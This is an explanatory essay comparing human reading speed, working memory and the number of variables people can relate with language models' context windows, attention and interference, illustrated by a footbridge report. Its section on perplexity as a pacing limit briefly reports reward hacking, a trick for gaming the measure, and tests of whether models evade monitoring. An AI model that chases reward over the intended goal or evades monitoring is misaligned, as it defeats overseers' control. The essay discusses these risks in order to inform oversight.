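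Jiang also points out that a few words can convey a great deal to someone who shares the speaker's knowledge. From "The support is on rollers," an engineer can infer how the beam will expand in summer and which forces the support cannot resist. The bit rate measures only the information the sentence adds, and most of what the engineer understands was already in long-term memory. Jiang also leaves open whether people think faster than they can act.

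Other experiments challenge the idea of a constant rate. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) examined a task in which people use what they see to guide a continuous movement. It separated the predictable part of the movement from the part that corrects errors, and the information rate of the corrections rose with the difficulty of the task. This suggests that people adjust their effort, but not that they can reach thousands of bits a second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates a lower rate, 3 to 4 bits a second, for cognitive control, which selects and prioritises what the mind works on.

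Zheng and Meister also consider whether people absorb far more than they can report. Their example is kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. A visible change in the brain can therefore reflect very little information. The example is weaker evidence about everything else people may learn without noticing, so whether they absorb far more than they can report remains an open question.

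### How long it takes to read what a model reads and writes

Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies, *How many words do we read per minute?*, puts the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 317 tokens a minute, or just over five a second.

| Text | Tokens | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The footbridge report | 8,000 | 6,000 | 25 minutes |
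| A long model output | 128,000 | 96,000 | 6 hours 43 minutes |
| An input that fills a large context window | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 52 hours 31 minutes |

Reading the million-token input would take more than six eight-hour days without breaks. A speed reader who skims at 700 words a minute could finish in about 18 hours but would understand less of it. The times in the table are probably too short for technical material, because Brysbaert's average is for ordinary prose and an engineer has to stop reading to check a formula.

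Models produce text much faster than people do. In 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured output speeds of roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second for most leading commercial models. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 128,000 tokens in 21 minutes, and a person needs about 19 times as long to read them. Assuming 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, as for the typist, the model produces about 375 bits a second.

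Models take in text faster still, because they can process many input tokens in parallel. In a 2024 demonstration, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took roughly a minute to answer a question about more than 800,000 tokens of computer code, which a person would need over 40 hours to read. Such an answer can be wrong, and a person would need those 40 hours to check it against the whole input.

### Reviewers with twice as many papers

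Scientific papers have become easier to write but not easier to read, and this is already affecting the preprint server arXiv. Researchers post papers there, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen them. Its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described as a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to the Times Higher Education article *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

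Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have increased similarly. Its two previous editions drew about 800 each, and in November 2026 the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. If each paper has 15,000 words and three people read it in full at 238 words a minute, the reading alone would take about 5,200 hours, compared with 2,500 for 800 papers. Reviewers read mathematical work far more slowly, because they have to check whether each step follows from the last.

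The committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) attributes part of the problem to AI, which has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now allows each author at most five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The video gives reviewers some evidence of whether the author understands the result, but they still have to check the proof.

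The arXiv and STOC figures measure volume, not how many errors reviewers miss. Reviewers may be missing more errors, or they may be rejecting weak papers sooner and spending as much time as before on the rest. They may also be using AI themselves, which STOC permits.

### Shannon's guessing game

The figure of 1 bit per character goes back to an experiment by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon showed a person the beginning of a text and asked them to guess the next character, either one of the 26 letters or a space. The person kept guessing until they were right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. In one passage of 102 characters, the person guessed 79 correctly on the first try and 8 more on the second.

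This produces a list of numbers, mostly ones. Shannon imagined giving the list to an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Whenever the list has a 3, the twin's third guess is the right character, so the twin can reconstruct the passage without seeing it. The list therefore contains all the information in the text, and its entropy is an upper limit on the entropy of the text. Shannon also derived a lower limit from the same counts. For people who could see the previous 100 characters, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, which would put the typist at 6 to 13 bits a second.

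In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet money on the next character in a text. The bets show how confident people were in each guess, which the order of their guesses doesn't. A person who is almost sure stakes nearly everything on one character, so the winnings show how much probability they gave to the right answer. This method gave about 1.3 bits per character.

Language models are better than people at predicting the next token in a text. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked people to name the next token in text from the web. Participants were right about 30% of the time, less often than small language models. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed people the real next token beside an alternative, asked how likely each was, and used the answers to estimate the probabilities people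 assign to tokens. By this measure, people did worse than even GPT-3 Ada, a small model from 2020.

The comparison favours the models because they had trained on billions of tokens, while the participants had little experience of dividing text into tokens and might have improved with more. GPT-3 Ada was also far worse than most adults at answering questions or following an argument, so a system can be better than people at predicting text without being better at using it.

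### Perplexity as a yardstick

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is *perplexity*. The model reads text that it did not see in training, and at each position researchers note the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The tokens carry 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is the same as if there were four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, also called *loss*.

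In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of AI progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

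In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. They would use perplexity, which they call the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity alone cannot show how a model's general ability compares with people's. Small models had overtaken people at next-token prediction by 2022, when people were still better at most other intellectual tasks. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, which is more predictable than ordinary English, and gives no human score for that code. Anyone setting a limit would have to choose it by testing what models at each level can do.

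The scale is also hard to interpret because, as Pachocki acknowledges, some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable loss. If the lowest possible loss is 0.30, the same improvement removes only 15%.

Scores are hard to compare between companies because, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they depend on the test data and on the *tokenizer*, the software that splits text into tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 1,000 bits on a passage, but one tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses are 4 and 5 bits per token, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this difference, but companies would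 still need to agree on a test text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results, such as a correct solution or a working program. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

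Kaplan compared loss with a capability score that Anthropic calculates using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The figures for OpenAI's models appear in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
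| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, and that badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal.

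Companies could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, and it would pass any limit. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while a limit is in force, which would allow a sudden jump in capability if someone lifted or broke the limit. They still support a limit with an independent judge, because it would delay more capable models and companies could improve the rules later.

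According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also recommends outside auditors who work inside the companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor.

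## How much people can hold and relate in working memory

An engineer reading the footbridge report at 238 words a minute sees the first steel strength on page 2 and the second on page 9, about a quarter of an hour later. Working memory holds only about four chunks, and people struggle to relate more than about four variables at a time. Training and written notes can greatly increase how much a person stores, but they do less to increase how much a person can relate.

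### From seven items to four

The best-known estimate of working-memory capacity is seven items. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) considered two possible reasons why people can repeat only short lists. Memory might hold a fixed number of bits, or it might hold a fixed number of chunks, regardless of how many bits each chunk contains.

A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so the seven digits that people can typically repeat carry about 23. If bits set the limit, people should also manage 23 binary digits, but only two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand. Miller describes an experiment by Hayes that tested this:

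| Material | Bits per item | Items expected from a 23-bit limit | Items recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 1 | 23 | about 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | 7 | about 7 |
| One-syllable words | about 10 | 2.3 | about 5 |

People recalled far fewer binary digits than a 23-bit memory limit would allow, but twice as many words as it would allow. Memory therefore depends mainly on the number of chunks, although people recall somewhat fewer when each one carries more information.

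Miller did not regard seven items as a precise limit on memory. People can also identify only about six musical tones without confusing them, but Miller suspected that the similarity between these numbers was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Cowan (2001) argues in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that working memory holds about four chunks, and that people reach seven through rehearsal and grouping. *Rehearsal* means silently repeating items to keep them available. A person might recall eight digits by rehearsing five of them while keeping the other three in mind. *Grouping* combines several items into one chunk. Someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters FBICBSIBMIRS can remember four chunks instead of twelve separate letters.

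Experimenters can prevent most rehearsal by having people repeat a word such as "the" while they listen to a list. Cowan found nine suitable studies of this kind, which provided 17 estimates of capacity. Sixteen were between three and five items, and the other was 2.4.

Cowan's own team had people match rhyming pictures in a computer game while ignoring lists of digits played through headphones. Occasionally the game stopped, and the players had to report the digits they had just heard. They recalled about 3.5 digits in the correct positions, however long the list was, compared with 5.4 when they had listened to the list. Individual averages ranged from about two to almost six, so an evaluator's own capacity may be well above or below four.

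A weakness in Cowan's argument is that few of the studies behind it checked directly whether each item was a separate chunk. Cowan partly infers this from how closely the results agree. Chen and Cowan later controlled the chunks by teaching people some words in pairs beforehand. When people could not rehearse, they remembered about three units, whether these were single words or learned pairs. They could therefore recall about twice as many words from learned pairs, as a limit on chunks predicts. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts young adults' capacity at three to five meaningful items.

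### Measuring capacity with coloured squares

Many researchers use pictures instead of words, because pictures shown briefly are hard to rehearse. In 1997, Luck and Vogel showed people between one and twelve small coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a blank of nine tenths of a second, the squares reappeared, sometimes with one in a new colour, and people said whether anything had changed. They were nearly always right with up to three squares, slightly worse with four, and much worse with more.

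Cowan's formula converts such results into a number of remembered items, K. It applies to a version of the task in which only one square reappears, so the person knows which square to judge. If the person remembers K of the N squares, the probability that they remember this one is K/N, and in that case they answer correctly. Otherwise they guess, saying "changed" with some probability g. A correct "changed" is a hit and a wrong one is a false alarm, so the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are:

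H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

The guessing term is the same in both equations, so it disappears when F is subtracted from H. This leaves H − F = K/N, or:

K = N(H − F)

For example, if a person sees six squares and has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, their K is 6 × (0.80 − 0.15), or 3.9. They remember 65% of the squares and guess when tested on the other 35%. They say "changed" on about 43% of those guesses (0.15/0.35).

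When the whole display reappears, a person who has noticed no change has to guess whether anything in it changed. Every false alarm is then a guess, so F equals g, and the formula becomes K = N(H − F)/(1 − F). With the same rates, K is 4.6 instead of 3.9, so a researcher who uses the wrong formula can be off by more than half an item.

Neither formula can give a K larger than the number of squares shown. *Transdiagnostic comparison of visual working memory capacity in bipolar disorder and schizophrenia* used four items on every trial, so a participant who could remember five would still score at most 4. In *Task-irrelevant abrupt onsets differentially impact value-related orienting and maintenance*, people saw three, six or eight squares, and the researchers averaged K across the three display sizes. The median was 3.16, and the range was 1.78 to 4.89. The average probably understates capacity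 a little, because someone who can remember four squares would score 3, 4 and 4, which average 3.67.

The estimate also depends on what people have to detect. Rensink reports in *Four-sight in Hindsight* that experiments imply a capacity of four items for detecting a change but only one for detecting the absence of change. An engineer who needs to confirm that several dimensions in a revised drawing are unchanged may therefore have to check them one at a time.

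### Slots or a shared resource

Cowan's formula assumes that a person either remembers a square or knows nothing about it. On this view, working memory has a fixed number of slots, each holding one chunk. Other psychologists think people divide a limited resource among everything they are trying to remember, so each memory becomes less precise as they add items.

A person shown eight colours would remember four well and have to guess the rest if working memory has four slots, but would remember all eight roughly if it is a shared resource. In a simple version of the resource theory, the variance of the error is proportional to the number of items, so the typical error grows with the square root of that number. Someone who is typically off by 10 degrees on a colour wheel when remembering one colour would be off by 20 degrees with four colours and about 28 with eight.

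Evidence for slots comes from the way people guess. The equations above imply that H = F + K/N. If changes become more common during an experiment, people will say "changed" more often when they guess, which should raise hits and false alarms by the same amount. A graph of H against F should be a straight line with a slope of 1, whereas the signal detection model behind d′ predicts a curve. *An assessment of fixed-capacity models of visual working memory* (Rouder, Morey and colleagues, 2008) found straight lines with a slope of 1.0.

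Adam, Vogel and Awh found further evidence in 2017 by asking people to report every colour in a display, in any order. With six colours, people's first few answers were fairly accurate, but their last few were often no better than random guesses. However, the same result could occur if people shared a memory resource unevenly among the colours, because a colour that received very little of it would be hard to distinguish from one they hadn't stored at all.

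Thiele, Pratte and Rouder (2011) consider a result by Bays and Husain perhaps the most forceful challenge to the idea that working memory has a fixed number of slots. People saw a set of coloured squares, and half a second later one square reappeared slightly to the left or right of its old position. Bays and Husain reported perfect performance even with large numbers of squares. If people had only four slots, they would have to guess about some squares and would sometimes be wrong. One possible reply is that people remembered the overall pattern of the squares as a single chunk.

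Complex objects also seem to take up more capacity than simple ones, though this is disputed. In 2004, Alvarez and Cavanagh estimated that people could remember about 4.4 coloured squares but only 1.6 shaded cubes, which suggests that each cube uses more of a shared resource. Awh, Barton and Vogel replied in 2007 that people may have remembered the cubes but failed to tell similar ones apart. When a cube changed into a different kind of object, such as a Chinese character, people detected the change about as well as they detected changes in colour.

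In 2020, Schurgin, Wixted and Brady proposed a model without slots. They pointed out that colours far from the original on a colour wheel all look about equally different from it. A person with a weak memory of a colour may therefore choose any of these distant colours about equally often, which looks like random guessing. Their model fits people's errors using a single value of memory strength, d′, for each condition.

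These experiments have not settled the dispute, but psychologists agree that working memory has a limited capacity. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* lists this limit among five features that all the main theories share.

The limit may instead apply to the links between items rather than to the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on a word chosen at random. They made more errors with longer lists, but they nearly always chose another word from the same list rather than one that had not been on it. They knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged.

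Cowan's experiment with ignored digits fits this explanation. When the researchers gave credit for correct digits in any position, adults scored over 90% on lists of four to six digits. Guessing inflates that figure, because no digit appeared twice in a list, but it is still far higher than the score for digits in their correct positions.

If Oberauer is right, an engineer can remember both 275 and 355 and still miss the fault in the report, because they no longer know which figure belongs to which beam. Writing down which beam each figure belongs to would help more than repeating the numbers.

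### How many variables people can relate

An evaluator often has to work out how several facts affect one another, and the number of facts is a poor guide to the difficulty. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) measures difficulty by *relational complexity*, the number of variables that a person must consider together in the hardest step of a task. Counting a box of peas takes many steps but has low relational complexity, because each step involves only the next pea and the running total.

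The main example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, it involves two variables, money and restaurant. The importance of the occasion adds a third if it changes how much the person is willing to spend. Hunger adds a fourth if it makes the person extravagant unless they are really poor. The person can't consider hunger separately, because its effect depends on the money available.

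A short question can also be hard for this reason. An example is "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" The day before yesterday was Sunday, five days before Friday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Everyone knows the days of the week, but most people have to work out how the parts of the sentence fit together before they can divide the problem into steps.

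Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process about one relation among four variables at a time. Halford tested this limit with a different team in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed participants bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and had them complete a written description of each graph. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data.

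The graphs showed *interactions*, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people rate chocolate cake 7 when it is fresh and 6 when it is frozen, and carrot cake 8 when fresh and 4 when frozen. Freshness adds 1 point for chocolate and 4 for carrot, and this 3-point difference is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If the difference is 3 points for iced cakes but 1 for plain ones, there is a three-way interaction between freshness, flavour and icing. Each additional variable adds another layer of differences and doubles the number of bars, from 4 for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one.

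A graph with more bars might be harder just because there is more to look at. To control for this, the researchers compared a three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions that had the same total number of bars and about the same amount of text. They compared four-way and three-way interactions in the same way.

| Variables in the interaction | Result |
|---|---|
| Three | More accurate and faster than with four |
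| Four | Significantly less accurate and slower than with three |
| Five | No better than guessing |

According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants also became less confident as the number of variables increased. One said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

Both papers' results put the limit near four variables, but the papers count variables slightly differently. In the restaurant example, the choice of restaurant is one of the four variables, so only three factors influence it. The four-way interactions have four factors, and the rating is a fifth variable. The experiment tested only one kind of problem, and people might manage more variables in a field where they have learned to combine them.

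*Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) proposes that the limit on relating variables is linked to the limit on remembering items. This fits Oberauer's results, because both tasks require people to keep track of which item has which role.

Halford warned that people with too many variables to consider may simplify the task and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure. An engineer might correctly check how a heavier deck affects the beams and how heat affects the supports, but still reach the wrong conclusion by not checking how heat changes the load the supports can bear.

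People handle more complex problems in two main ways. *Segmentation* divides a problem into steps that each involve few variables, as in the answer to the question about Friday. *Conceptual chunking* combines several variables into one, which hides the relations between them. For example, a steel rod with a cross-section of 2,000 square millimetres that carries 420,000 newtons has a stress of 210 megapascals. An engineer can compare that number with the strength of the steel without thinking about force or area. To find out what happens if the rod is thinner, they have to treat force and area as separate variables again.

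### Larger chunks

Experts get around the limit on storage mainly by having larger chunks. In a 1973 experiment, Chase and Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

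Three players are too few to show how large the effect is. Later experiments found that masters have a small advantage with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur by chance. Cowan cites work by Gobet and Simon in which chess experts differed from other players in the size of their chunks but not the number. Gobet and Simon call the largest chunks *templates*.

The same can happen in engineering. In Europe, 275 and 355 are standard grades of structural steel, so an engineer can remember each as a familiar material instead of as three digits. An AI system that proposes an unusual structure removes some of this advantage, as the random positions did for the chess master.

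A person can also learn a code that makes larger chunks. Miller describes how Sidney Smith practised converting groups of three binary digits into single digits from 0 to 7, so that the 18 digits 101000100111001110 become the six digits 504716. Smith could remember 12 converted digits, and so 36 binary digits. With groups of four or five, Smith could remember about 40 binary digits. Twenty other people who had studied such codes for only five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than expected from the number of converted digits they could remember. Miller suggests that the conversion has to become almost automatic, because otherwise a person misses part of the next group while still converting the previous one.

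### A trained memory for 80 digits

In 1980, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported on a student, SF, who practised remembering random digits for more than 230 hours over about 20 months. The researchers read out the digits at one a second. SF could repeat about seven at the start and 79 at the end, an increase from 23 bits to about 262.

SF was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned other groups into ages or dates, combined the groups into larger clusters, and remembered where each group belonged. With four digits in a group and four groups in a cluster, five clusters hold 80 digits.

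The groups stayed small, at about three or four digits. Cowan explains that to form a new chunk, a person has to hold all its parts in mind at once, which limits it to about four parts. But each part can be a chunk the person has already learned, so there is no obvious limit to how large chunks can become with practice.

When the researchers switched from digits to letters, SF could remember only about six letters. The training had given him a large set of meanings for digits and a way to organise them, but had not enlarged his working memory. An evaluator who has become very good at checking one kind of AI output may therefore have no advantage with another.

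### Long-term working memory

Working memory that holds four chunks can't hold eighty digits in twenty groups, so SF must have kept most of them in long-term memory. In 1995, Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that experts can store new information there quickly and retrieve it almost as easily as from working memory. They called this *long-term working memory*. The expert keeps a few cues active, and each cue leads to a body of organised information. For example, a waiter who has learned to remember dinner orders can link each dish to a seat and a course, then recall the dishes by going through the seats.

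Experiments with interruptions suggest that readers don't need to keep the story so far in working memory. In studies that Ericsson and Kintsch review, readers who stopped partway through a text to do an unrelated task took slightly longer over the next sentence but understood the text about as well as readers who weren't interrupted. If they had been relying on working memory to hold the story, the task should have erased it.

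Long-term working memory lets experts keep more information available for longer. It works only where they have suitable knowledge, and similar items can still interfere with one another. Cowan also argues that anything a person deliberately recalls must pass through the same store of about four chunks. An engineer may be able to recall any part of a familiar bridge design but can still consider only a few parts at once.

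### Writing things down

People can store information outside their heads whatever their expertise. Cowan mentions an experiment in which people learned to use their fingers to remember extra digits. Notes on paper hold far more and can record which figure belongs to which beam.

Storing information externally can also free capacity for other things. In a 2015 experiment by Storm and Stone, people studied one list of words in a computer file and then another. They remembered more of the second list if they had been able to save the first.

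Notes are less help with relational complexity. Participants in Halford's 2005 experiment could refer to the graphs instead of memorising the bars, but they still could not interpret five-way interactions. Working on paper does let a person break the problem into steps. To calculate a five-way interaction from 32 bars, they can subtract the bars in pairs, then subtract the 16 results in pairs, and continue until one number is left. That takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. The person can verify the final number this way and still be unable to explain what it means for the cakes.

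Notes can also be wrong without the reader realising it. In 2019, Risko and colleagues let people save lists of words, then secretly added a word to one of the lists. People often did not notice and later recalled the extra word as if it had been on the original list. An engineer who relies on an AI system's summary of the footbridge report is even less likely to notice such a change, because they may never have read the original. They should check the figures that matter against the report itself.

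## How language models store and retrieve what is in their context

A twelve-page report on a footbridge fits into a current language model's context window, but the model may still give the wrong steel strength for a beam. Even with a larger window, similar items in the context interfere with one another, and accuracy falls when an answer depends on a long chain of steps.

### Windows of about a million tokens

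OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million tokens and the same output limit, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists up to one million. All three companies released newer models in November 2026 with no larger windows. A roundup by the technology site TecAdmin (2026) gives 1.05 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and one million each for Claude Fable 5.2, the Gemini 4 models and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

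An input of 922,000 tokens could hold the footbridge report about 115 times. GPT-3, released in 2020, had a window of only 2,048 tokens, or about three pages (Tran and Saparov, 2026, *GraphNIAH*). It therefore could not have compared the steel strength on page 2 with the one on page 9 unless someone had put the two pages together in its input.

Models can repeat what is in their context window far better than people can repeat what they have just heard. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models memory tests from psychology. All six repeated lists of 50 digits with at least 99% accuracy, while people typically manage about seven digits. When the models had to repeat 15 digits backwards, their accuracy fell to between 0% and 83%, depending on the model. People can typically reverse about five digits.

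### The attention calculation

An attention head works with three lists of numbers for each token, which it calculates from the model's internal representation of that token. The *query* of the current token determines which earlier tokens will get high scores. Each earlier token has a *key*, which the head compares with the query, and a *value*, which is the content the token contributes. For a query q and an earlier token j with key kⱼ and value vⱼ, the head calculates:

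scoreⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σ exp(scoreᵢ)

output = Σ weightⱼ vⱼ

The model computes q · kⱼ by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Each list has d numbers, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing merely because the lists are long.

Suppose a model has to give the strength of beam A, and the earlier tokens are "275" (the strength of beam A), "355" (the strength of beam B) and "deck". The query is the list (2, 2, 0, 0), whose numbers stand for "steel strength", "beam A", "beam B" and "part of the bridge", in that order. In a real model the lists are much longer, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.

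| Earlier token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.867 | (1, 0) |
| 355 | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.117 | (0, 1) |
| deck | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.016 | (0, 0) |

For "275", the product is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2, or 8, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 4. Each value has two numbers, one for the answer 275 and one for 355. The output is the weighted average of the values, (0.87, 0.12), which strongly favours the right answer but still gives the wrong one a small weight.

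This calculation leaves the keys and values of all three tokens available for the next step, when a different query may give "deck" the highest weight. But the exponential of any number is positive, so every earlier token gets some weight, and these small weights add up. If the report lists 50 other strengths that each score 2, "275" still has by far the highest score, but its weight falls from 0.87 to 0.13, and most of the output comes from the other strengths.

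Multiplying all the scores by a number greater than 1 before taking the exponentials sharpens attention. With a factor of 1.5, the weight on "275" in the three-token example rises to 0.95. Sharpening helps only if the problem is in the weights. A head's output passes through many later layers, which may mix it with the output of other heads or fail to use it.

### Misreading the right item

The N-back task, in which the test-taker judges whether a letter matches the one N places earlier, can show where retrieval goes wrong. In the sequence T, K, M, T with N = 2, the last T is not a match, because the letter two places earlier is K. But there is a T three places earlier, and people often say "match" by mistake. Psychologists call a repeat at the wrong distance a *lure*.

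In October 2026, Gong reported an N-back experiment with 15 models. Each model got an instruction, three solved examples and a sequence of 24 letters with the correct answers to the earlier letters filled in, so that one mistake could not cause another. The models' median d′ fell as N increased:

| N | Median d′ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.52 |

With N = 2, the models typically labeled 79% of the lures one place away from the target as matches, compared with 4% of the other nonmatching letters.

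Gong compared two explanations for the models' mistakes. Attention may be too imprecise to separate the target from its neighbours, or it may find the target while content from other letters corrupts the answer. To decide between them, Gong examined *misses*, where the model failed to report a true match. The attention heads that mattered most for the task were off target in only 16% of misses with N = 2, and in 7% and 8% with N = 3 and N = 4. In the remaining misses, they gave the target's position at least as much weight as the positions on either side. Sometimes the heads' output already favoured the wrong answer, and sometimes it favoured the right one but later layers lost it.

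With lures, the heads usually attended to the wrong position, because they match the letter regardless of its position. To avoid the mistake, a model also has to use information about how far back the letter was. The models' internal activations contained that information, and a simple classifier could use them to separate true matches from lures almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 1.00 for N = 2. The models' own answers separated them with an AUC of only 0.63.

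These measurements are correlations, so Gong also changed the models' internal calculations. Sharpening the most important heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letter stood at each non-target position raised d′ by 0.60. Removing the same amount of unrelated information had almost no effect, so the improvement came from reducing competition between letters.

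A formula from the paper, in simplified form, explains the difference:

d′ = (s + (1 − α)b) / √((1 − α)²D + Z)

Here s is the signal from the target, b is the bias that lures cause, D is the variance that competing letters add and Z is the variance from everything else. The fraction of competing content the experimenter removes is α. If s = 2, b = −0.5, D = 3 and Z = 1, d′ is 0.75 with nothing removed and 1.32 with half removed. Sharpening one head reduces only the competing content that passes through that head, which is little if the head already attends mostly to the target. The formula predicts that removing all the competing content helps most, giving a d′ of 2 in this example. In the experiment, complete removal helped less than removing half, and Gong's model doesn't explain why.

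Removing competing content can only be used to test the cause, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the target. The models tested were versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The larger models in this range benefited more from the removal. This suggests that interference doesn't disappear with size, but it is weak evidence about models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

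A model can also get a low N-back score because it is doing an easier task than the one it was given. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, showed models a mark that moved around a grid and asked them to compare its position with the one two or three steps earlier. The models' answers mostly reflected whether the mark had moved since the previous step. Gong checked for this in the letter task and found that the models' answers best fitted the correct rule in 76 of 90 cases. All the exceptions involved small models and an N of at least 4.

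### Outdated values that stay in view

The footbridge project might go through 20 revisions, each with a new steel strength for every beam. If the model has the full history in its context window, the outdated strengths make it harder to recall the current ones. Psychologists call this effect *proactive interference*.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested a wide range of models on a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "tools" and "visual art". Each category received between 3 and 400 words in turn, and at the end the model had to give the latest word for each. The instructions named the categories before and after the stream.

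Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. A model that drops from 90% to 80% between 25 and 50 updates should be at about 70% with 100. Most wrong answers were earlier words from the same category. The largest models still had fairly high accuracy at 400 updates, while the accuracy of most medium-sized ones had fallen to zero.

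When Wang and Sun added updates but kept the input length constant, accuracy declined in the same way, so longer input alone does not explain the decline. Larger models resisted interference better, and the size of the context window made no significant difference. Telling a model to forget the earlier updates, or marking them as outdated, barely helped.

Wang and Sun contrast this with experiments in which people's accuracy stops falling once a certain amount of outdated information has built up. One explanation is that people can break the link between an item and its old value before they store the new one. People wouldn't necessarily do better on the same test, since nobody can keep 46 changing values in mind.

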